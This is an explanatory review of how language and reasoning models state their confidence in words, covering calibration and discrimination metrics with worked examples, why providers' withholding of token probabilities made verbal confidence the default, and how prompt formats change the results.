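# Stated confidence in reasoning models: how it is used as a reliability signal and how well it works

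## What is verbal confidence, and how is it scored?

Verbal confidence is a language model's statement, in a number or a phrase, of how likely its answer is to be correct. People often use this statement to decide how much to trust an answer from a reasoning model, which is a model that writes out its working at length before answering.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a model called R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model's reasoning began with Solon, moved on to Cleisthenes, and ruled out Pericles as too late. The researchers had told the model to finish with its answer and its confidence, chosen from ten bands ranging from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). With a plain number in place of the band, a response in this format ends "Answer: Cleisthenes. Confidence: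 90%". Cleisthenes is correct, but a single answer can't show whether 90% was the right figure, so researchers score confidence over many answers.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Some providers hide or summarise the trace. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write a response as a triple $(r, a, c)$ of the trace, the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A checker compares the answer with the known solution and supplies $z$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The standard scores use only $c$ and $z$.

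The same scores apply to three other signals that compete with verbal confidence.

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability, called the token probability, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives a probability for the whole string, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Users can see these numbers only if the provider releases them, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the makers of leading closed reasoning models generally do not.

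Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs on the same question that give the same answer. If eight out of ten runs end in "Cleisthenes", the score is 0.8. Measuring it requires no special access to the model beyond the ability to repeat the question, but Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) note in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that each extra run of a reasoning model requires generating another full trace.

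A hidden-state probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict correctness or confidence from the model's internal activations. They need access to those activations and usually a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Verbal confidence needs one run and the text that comes out of it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure can be good in two quite separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so that a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it attaches 70%. In symbols:

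$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are. A model that gave 31% confidence to every right answer and 30% to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, calls calibration "absolute calibration" and discrimination "failure prediction".

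Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right, so all three have 60% accuracy. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer, and Model B states 60%. Model C states 95% confidence in its six right answers and 85% in its four wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its share of right answers, and ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

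$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. A lower ECE is better. All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. Model B's confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is zero. Model C's answers fall in two bins. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in the 95% bin and by 0.85 in the 85% bin, where every answer is wrong, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

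That 0.37 depends on where the bin edges fall. With five wide bins instead of ten, 85% and 95% share a bin, the average confidence in it is 0.91, and Model C's ECE drops to 0.31 although its output is unchanged. Real data show the same effect. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models, which are not reasoning models, on 842 questions. With ten bins, their hidden-state probe had an ECE of 0.034, nearly the same as verbal confidence at 0.033. With fifteen bins, the probe was clearly worse, at 0.050 compared with 0.037. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. Some benchmarks publish a root-mean-square version of ECE, which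 squares the gaps before averaging them.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed this score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, and it involves no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower score is again better. Each of Model A's right answers scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for a mean of 0.33. Model B's right answers score 0.16 and its wrong ones 0.36, for a mean of 0.24. Model C's right answers score almost 0 and its wrong ones 0.7225, for a mean of 0.29.

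The squaring has a useful consequence. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected score works out to

$$(c - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when $c = p$, so stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and some developers use such rules as training rewards. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECE is not a proper scoring rule by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. An estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5, the average accuracy over the whole set, got a perfect ECE of 0.00, the same as an oracle that was given every outcome in advance. The oracle's Brier score was also 0.00, but the constant estimator's was 0.25.

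A result that Ghosh and colleagues take from meteorology (Murphy, 1973) splits the Brier score into parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence (lower is better). Resolution is how far the accuracy of those groups spreads around the overall accuracy (higher is better). Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models here. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which gives 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33 for Model A, 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Model B, and 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.29 for Model C. Model C is very poorly calibrated, but its resolution is the highest possible at 60% accuracy and offsets most of its reliability term.

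Ghosh and colleagues found a pattern like Model B's in their data. On the same 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, verbal confidence had roughly half the ECE of agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but also half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because the scores clustered near the overall accuracy. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, the verbal score never rose above 0.50. These were calibrated scores derived from five verbal labels. The raw percentages were much more like Model A's. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses.

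### AUROC

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a plot of true positives against false positives at every possible cut-off, but the area has a simpler reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

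*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. Models A and B give both answers in every pair the same confidence, so they score 0.5, which is chance. Model C gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 pairs and scores 1.0.

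AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can be perfect even when the scores are useless as probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a model whose highest confidence over 10,000 cases is 0.001. Its AUROC could still be 1, although anyone reading its scores as probabilities would conclude that it was almost never right.

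AUROC has a less obvious weakness, which Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation. One of their estimators scored answers only by how hard the question was, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same score. It still reached an AUROC of 0.83. A respectable AUROC over a mix of easy and hard questions may therefore reflect only an ability to tell which questions are hard. That is useful, but less so than telling whether a particular answer is wrong.

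### Which score for which use

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% on everything | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% if right, 85% if wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

Each column ranks A, B and C differently. By ECE, B is best, followed by A and then C. By Brier score, B is still best, but C is ahead of A. By AUROC, C is best, and A and B are tied.

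Which ranking to use depends on what someone wants to do with the confidence figure. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), an early evaluation of verbal confidence, links calibration to risk assessment and AUROC to telling right answers from wrong ones. A user who takes the figure at face value, for example to weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of paying an expert to check, needs answers given 60% confidence to be right about 60% of the time. Model B correctly leads this user to expect four wrong answers in ten, while Model A would lead them to expect one.

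Suppose the user can check only four answers. Model B gives every answer the same confidence, so its ratings don't help the user choose which four. Model C's four errors are the answers it rates at 85%, so checking its lowest-rated answers would catch them all. But a person who sees 85% beside an answer will probably accept it, and a rule such as "accept anything above 80%" lets through all four errors. Model C's ratings become useful for deciding what to accept only once somebody has marked enough of its past answers to find that those rated 95% are right and those rated 85% are wrong. Reading 95% as certainly right and 85% as certainly wrong then makes Model C perfect on all three scores. Relabelling can't do this for Model B, because all its answers would still share a single value.

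Bad calibration is therefore often easier to fix than bad ordering, provided that marked answers to similar questions exist. Del and colleagues choose AUROC for reasoning models because, they argue, self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale even where its ordering is informative. The Brier score is sensible for overall comparisons, but a mediocre score could come from either defect. *CALIBER* reports all three measures together, because confidence can match accuracy on average without distinguishing successes from failures.

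Yoon and colleagues found something close to Model C when they tested pairs of related models, one reasoning and one not, on multiple-choice questions. The non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they tended to choose the nearest option and state 85%. On the mathematics questions of the SuperGPQA benchmark, the non-reasoning model GLM-4-0414 had a better AUROC than its reasoning counterpart GLM-Z1-0414 (0.681 against 0.633), but a worse ECE (0.208 against 0.112) and a worse Brier score (0.256 against 0.216). Yoon and colleagues regard the AUROC advantage as unearned, because the model could tell its answer was wrong when it was not among the options.

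### Keeping only the most confident answers

Confidence is often used to decide which answers to accept. In selective prediction, a system keeps the answers whose confidence is above a threshold and withholds the rest, perhaps passing them to a person. A model can also abstain without an external threshold, by declining to answer or writing "I don't know".

Coverage is the share of answers kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the confidence signal is useful, the error rate too. The risk-coverage curve plots error against coverage. The accuracy-rejection curve gives the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Because the threshold only cuts a ranked list, performance depends on how well the signal ranks answers by likely correctness, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*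 (2026) observes.

With Model C, keeping the six most confident answers gives an error rate of zero. Keeping seven includes one wrong answer, which makes the rate 14%. It rises to 25% at eight answers, 33% at nine and 40% at all ten. Models A and B provide no ranking, so the system must pick answers at random and expect 40% of them to be wrong however many it keeps, which makes their curve flat.

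To reduce the curve to one figure, researchers take the area under it, abbreviated AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the version for a finite set of answers, in order from most to least confident:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. Model C scores 0.11. Models A and B score 0.40, if one averages over the possible orderings of tied answers. A model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower curve however poor its confidence, so comparisons between models of unequal accuracy often use the excess over the best ranking possible for the same set of answers. That excess is zero for Model C and 0.29 for the other two.

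On real questions, self-checking can reduce errors by a lot or a little compared with token likelihood. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had a Qwen model check its own answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and compared the resulting confidence with a score from average token likelihood. When the system kept the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, the error rate was 27% with self-checking and 37% with token likelihood. For a user who would tolerate 10% errors, the system could keep 46% of its answers with self-checking but less than 1% with token likelihood. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate only from 44% to 40% when the system kept 80% of its answers.

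A confidence threshold that gives 10% errors on old questions may give 15% on new ones, which is a problem for a user who has promised a particular error rate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this problem by tuning a threshold for each of a range of target error rates, then averaging how far the error rate on new questions is from the target. ECE averages over the whole scale of confidence, so it provides little information about whether a particular threshold will hold.

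### What counts as a right answer

All of these scores depend on $z$, which marks an answer as right or wrong. In work on verbal confidence, "answer quality" nearly always means this mark, given on a question with a known answer. Mei and colleagues restrict their definition of calibration to questions with an explicit correct answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions on which models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. It contains only multiple-choice questions and questions with one short, checkable answer, because its organisers prohibited open-ended questions.

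Automatic marking makes mistakes even on trivia questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions, then checked by hand every answer that had been marked wrong. Several were right. "James Hazell" had been rejected because the key had "Hazell", and another key listed ten Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors when the model's answer, eight, was correct. After these corrections and the removal of one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Apparent calibration also improved, because a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong. On the corrected data, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and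 0.937 for Sonnet 5. These figures are rough because they rest on nine errors by one model and eight by the other.

Much of what people ask of these models, such as advice, summaries, plans and long reports, has no answer key. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard tools fail even for open-ended factual questions, because the possible answers are unlimited and correctness depends on meaning rather than wording. For longer text, it is unclear what a single confidence figure would even refer to, since a report may be mostly right but contain two errors and a doubtful inference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat how to define confidence and correctness for such text as an open research problem.

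A long text can be broken into separate claims, each with its own confidence. Meyer and colleagues tried this with short biographies of 20 people, using five claims from each, and had a second model check every claim against Wikipedia. The second model marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted by the article, but the researchers reviewed those 20 themselves and overturned 15 of the verdicts. The first model's average confidence was 83% for the five remaining false claims and 92% for the claims that the articles supported. Five errors are too few to establish how well claim-level confidence works, and biography is an easy case because claims can be checked against an encyclopedia. The study did not cover subjective advice or creative writing.

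## Why did verbal confidence become the default for reasoning models?

Until 2022, research on how sure a language model was of its answers relied mainly on token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, objected that these probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, not about whether a claim is true. If a claim can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even when the model is certain the claim is true.

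Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence. The target was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question, so if it got 30% of one kind of subtraction right, the target for every answer of that kind was 30%. They then tested the model on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence, which was no better than a constant guess. Lin and colleagues also argued that any model that outputs language can state a probability, and this practical argument later mattered more than the mixed results.

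Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic got good results from internal probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, showed it that answer, and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. Instead of asking for a percentage, they read off the probability that the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, this figure was poorly calibrated and hovered around 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that their largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. They also tried training a model to state, as a percentage, how confident it was that it could answer a question. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they dropped the idea, though they thought it worth returning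 to.

On this evidence, someone choosing a method in mid-2022 would probably have picked internal probabilities. That soon became harder because the most widely used models were now chat models. Companies tune these with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This tuning concentrates probability on the preferred answer, whether or not it is likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues had largely fixed this problem by dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which spreads probability more evenly across the possible answers. But this fix requires the raw scores, which many companies selling chat models did not provide.

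### The case for asking, and the case against

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested stated confidence on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, and in some versions for several guesses with a probability each. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. The abstract reports that stated confidence often halved expected calibration error (ECE) compared with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

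What they call the model's own probability needs a closer look. Since many of the models gave no token probabilities, Tian and colleagues ran each question ten times and took the share of runs that gave the most common answer. In the terms used here that is self-consistency, so the result most favourable to verbal confidence was not a direct comparison with token probabilities at all. The ECE figures for the two OpenAI models were:

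| Model and questions | Share of ten runs | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking the model for one guess and one confidence number halved ECE only on the trivia dataset. On the other two datasets, the large gains came from making the model list four candidate answers. With Claude 1 on SciQ, a single stated number did worse than the share of ten runs that gave the same answer (0.265 against 0.216). All the questions tested factual recall, and Tian and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for reasoning.

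A month later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* reported much less encouraging results from tests that did include reasoning. It tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight question sets ranging from school arithmetic to professional law. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whatever the question. GPT-4 did best, with an average AUROC of 0.627, while the others scored between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance. In one test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step, got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the errors because it was the same for every answer.

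The same paper found that agreement among five runs was a much better guide on those problems, raising AUROC for GPT-3.5 from 0.548 to 0.927. It advised practitioners to ask for several guesses with probabilities, repeat the request several times, and combine the results. So the early literature did not recommend relying on one stated confidence from one run. Doing so became common practice with reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. The reasons had more to do with the other signals than with any improvement in stated confidence.

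### Providers that withhold token probabilities

Developers request token probabilities with a setting usually called "logprobs". A version of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models* from about mid-2025 lists logprobs among the settings that reasoning models do not support. The page covers OpenAI's models as Microsoft sells them, from o1-preview to o3-pro.

OpenAI's own service had the same restriction. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user asks for another way to score confidence and learns that no reasoning model since o1-preview has provided logprobs. A later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error developers received from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

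The restriction depended more on whether a model was reasoning than on which model it was. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on that forum, a developer gets token probabilities from GPT-5.1 by setting its reasoning effort to "none", but loses them when asking for output in a fixed data format. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as that model's lowest and default setting. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, requesting token probabilities at any higher setting produced an error, so users could not get them while the model was reasoning.

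Even when a model's weights are public, a hosted service may not provide its token probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four reasoning models through Google's infrastructure. Token probabilities were available for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B, but not for Kimi K2 Think or GPT-oss-120B, although anyone with enough hardware can download and run both. Kumaran works at Google DeepMind and used an internal interface to Gemini, so the paper doesn't show whether outside customers could get Gemini's token probabilities.

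### Why the answer's token probability is nearly always high

Access to token probabilities would solve only part of the problem. In the council of 500 example, the model has already compared Solon with Cleisthenes in its trace and chosen Cleisthenes by the time it writes "Answer:". The next word largely repeats that conclusion, so its probability is close to 1. The probability would be just as high if the model had wrongly chosen Solon.

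The point can be put more exactly. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer. The model's overall probability of giving answer $a$ is an average over all the traces it might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The token probability at the end of a run is only the last factor, $p(a \mid x, r)$, for the one trace the model wrote. A finished trace usually settles the answer, so this factor is near 1 for that answer and near 0 for every other. Almost all the uncertainty is in which trace the model writes, $p(r \mid x)$. Suppose eight traces in ten lead to Cleisthenes and two to Solon, and the final token always has a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "Cleisthenes" is then about 0.79, but every run shows 0.99, including the two in ten that are wrong.

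Researchers can try measuring the answer probabilities before the model finishes reasoning. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) cut Gemini's trace off at 90% of its length and told the model to answer from the reasoning so far. On simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches had higher contrast, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full trace, and the probabilities still varied enough to help predict which answers were right.

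On harder questions there may be no good point at which to cut the trace. Kumaran cut it at 95% on difficult questions from SuperGPQA, most of which had ten options. At that point Gemini often had not yet settled on an option, and its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.52). After the full trace the AUROC was still only 0.58, while saturation, a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were on one option, had risen from about 9% to 71%. Cutting the trace also requires the raw trace, a way to feed part of it back to the model, and token probabilities at the end, and a closed provider may withhold any of these.

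One could instead use the probabilities of all the tokens in the trace, but Kumaran notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure confidence from them. A fluent trace can also be wrong throughout. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

This weakness changed which signal was more reliable. In Kumaran's tests, token probability predicted correctness better than verbal confidence for non-reasoning models, but verbal confidence was the better predictor in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and question set where both were available.

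### What the other methods cost

Given the sum over traces, self-consistency is an obvious remedy, but its cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. Tian and colleagues stopped at ten runs per question partly to save money, and the models they tested answered in a few words, while reasoning models write far more. In a sample response published by Microsoft, o1 used 1,843 tokens to answer a beginner's programming question, 448 of them for hidden reasoning. Ten runs at that length would take more than 18,000 tokens, whereas adding "Confidence: 90%" to a single response takes only a few.

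Training a model to report its confidence takes work up front, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of questions. To predict whether a model could answer a question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question, graded them, and retrained the whole model with an extra output for the prediction. When trained only on trivia, the model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Users of a closed model usually can't add such an output, and they can't read the activations that a hidden-state probe needs.

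A one-sentence prompt asking for a probability works on any model that can follow the instruction, through any interface that returns text. The same prompt can be used on models from different companies, which makes it especially convenient for comparing models.

### Is it really the only measure available?

Kumaran writes that verbal confidence is the only measure of confidence that many widely used models offer, whether or not they are reasoning models, and reports growing interest in it as a default reliability signal. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) write in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that calibration for generative models "must be measured via verbalized probabilities" because token probabilities are not directly accessible in deployment.

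That second statement is wrong as a general rule, and Hiremath and Hiremath's own study is a counterexample. They tested two Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so anyone who runs the models locally can read every token probability and activation. One of the two papers they cite for the rule, by Kadavath and colleagues, measured calibration from internal probabilities, not from stated percentages.

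Kumaran's statement is more careful, but it is too strong if taken literally. Repeated sampling works on any model that will answer the same question more than once, and Kumaran lists it among the established methods. Tian and colleagues found a way to approximate P(True) on closed models by asking for the True or False verdict several times and counting how often each came back. Both methods need only the model's text output, but they take several runs. With a single run of a closed reasoning model, a customer who sees only text can get a confidence figure only by asking for one.

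With that qualification, the statement is fair, and it explains why verbal confidence became standard. A company that handles millions of questions may not want to pay for ten reasoning traces per question, and a benchmark that compares closed models needs a signal that all of them can supply. These reasons concern cost and access, not accuracy. The most favourable early evidence on accuracy came from chat models answering factual questions, and Kumaran concludes that stated confidence tracks a model's willingness to stand by its answer more closely than it tracks correctness.

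## How is the number asked for, and how much does the method change it?

Researchers differ in how they word the one-sentence request for a confidence figure, where they put it and how they convert the reply to a number. The prompt in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) is typical. It gives the model a question and asks for the answer on one line and, on another, a whole-number confidence score from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). In pilot runs that didn't ask for a whole number, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90", which a program can't easily score.

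### One reply or two

Researchers can ask a model for its answer and its confidence in a single request, or ask for its confidence in a follow-up. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a follow-up with four non-reasoning models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A follow-up can't affect the answer already given, but it requires a second request.

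With a reasoning model, researchers must also decide whether to include the trace in the follow-up. Including it lets the model look for errors and doubts in the working; otherwise the model has only the answer to judge and may have to solve the problem again. Customers can't include the trace if their provider hides it.

Some researchers put the request inside the model's own reasoning. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a method from Yoon and colleagues in which the model finishes its reasoning and answer, and a short "nudge" phrase then leads it to pick a confidence label as if continuing its thoughts. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the researchers cut the reasoning off and added "Wait, let me estimate the confidence in my partial solution", and the model continued with a label.

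A follow-up can also change whether the model treats the answer it is rating as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a prompt in which the model has given the answer with one in which the user supplies the same answer. The rest of the request is almost identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of who gave the answer.

### Does it help to reason about confidence?

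*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) includes one prompt that allows only a score in square brackets and another that asks for an explanation before the score. A reasoning model already explains itself at length, so the prompt writer is choosing whether some of that reasoning should be about the confidence score.

Del and colleagues compared six arrangements on three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The model gave its confidence either in the same reply or in a second pass that read the full trace. In each case, the prompt asked for a plain number, told the model to check the reasoning first, or directed it to signs of certainty. The AUROC figures were:

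| Where | Instruction | Mathematics | Science and health | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply | Just give a number | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Same reply | Check the reasoning first | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Same reply | Reflect on how certain you are | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Second pass | Just give a number | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second pass | Check the reasoning first | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
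| Second pass | Look for hedging language | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

Looking for hedging language was the worst method in every subject. No other method was consistently the best, and plainly asking for the number in the same reply came within 0.02 of the best result in each subject, so the extra instructions helped very little. The differences in mathematics are also uncertain, because that average includes a set of only 60 competition problems. In the main experiment, the mathematics average for a single run had a standard deviation of 0.026.

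### Turning the reply into a probability

A program then has to extract the confidence from the text. Karmakar and Chatterjee's (2026) program for *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* accepts forms such as "75%", "0.75" and "75 out of 100", and rejects replies that contain several values. Labels must also be converted to numbers. This can be done with the midpoint of each band, so that "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0) becomes 0.95. Ghosh and colleagues had a version that gave each label the accuracy of the answers that carried it. That is circular because it builds correctness into the score, so they used a fixed value for each label instead.

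Scores on other scales need converting too. If the scale runs from $l$ to $u$, Dai and Wang convert a stated score $c$ with

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}$$

A score of 17 on a scale from 0 to 20 becomes 0.85 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 90 on a scale from 60 to 100 becomes 0.75. If the model ignored the unusual lower limit of 60 and meant "90%", the conversion understates its confidence.

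Where token probabilities are available, the same request can give finer detail. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* records the probability that the model assigns to every percentage from 0% to 100%, not just the percentage it would write, so two replies that both read "95%" can still differ in their recorded probabilities. Most users of closed reasoning models can't do this, for the reasons given in the previous section.

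### Asking for several answers

In the tests by Tian and colleagues, asking for four guesses, each with a probability, produced the largest improvements. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) asks for a full probability distribution. The model lists the plausible answers, adds "None of the above" if the question is open-ended, and assigns probabilities that must sum to 1. The most probable answer becomes the final answer, and its probability becomes the confidence. For the council of 500, a model might give Cleisthenes 0.80, Solon 0.15 and "None of the above" 0.05.

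When the probabilities must sum to 100%, the model has to lower one answer's probability to raise another's. Without this requirement, the probabilities of two competing guesses can add up to 110%, as in an example from Wang and colleagues.

They compared this format with a single stated confidence and with two guesses. The tests covered two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA), MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects, with up to ten options), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and a set of clinical diagnoses. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but the other two models in this table are. The figures are averages over the five datasets:

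| Model | Format | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One confidence | 0.660 | 0.273 | 0.268 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two guesses | 0.722 | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 | Full distribution | 0.743 | 0.182 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | One confidence | 0.643 | 0.396 | 0.412 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Two guesses | 0.689 | 0.364 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Full distribution | 0.691 | 0.280 | 0.262 |
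| GPT-5-mini | One confidence | 0.760 | 0.192 | 0.154 |
| GPT-5-mini | Two guesses | 0.768 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-mini | Full distribution | 0.778 | 0.160 | 0.104 |

The full distribution has the best average on every measure, but the gain is uneven across datasets. For GPT-5-mini, most of the improvement in Brier score came from MedXpertQA, where the model got about 44% right and was far too confident. The distribution cut ECE there from 0.425 to 0.211. On MedQA, where the model got about 94% right, it raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.081. Spreading probability over several answers lowers the confidence in the top answer, which helps when a model is overconfident but can hurt when its high confidence is justified.

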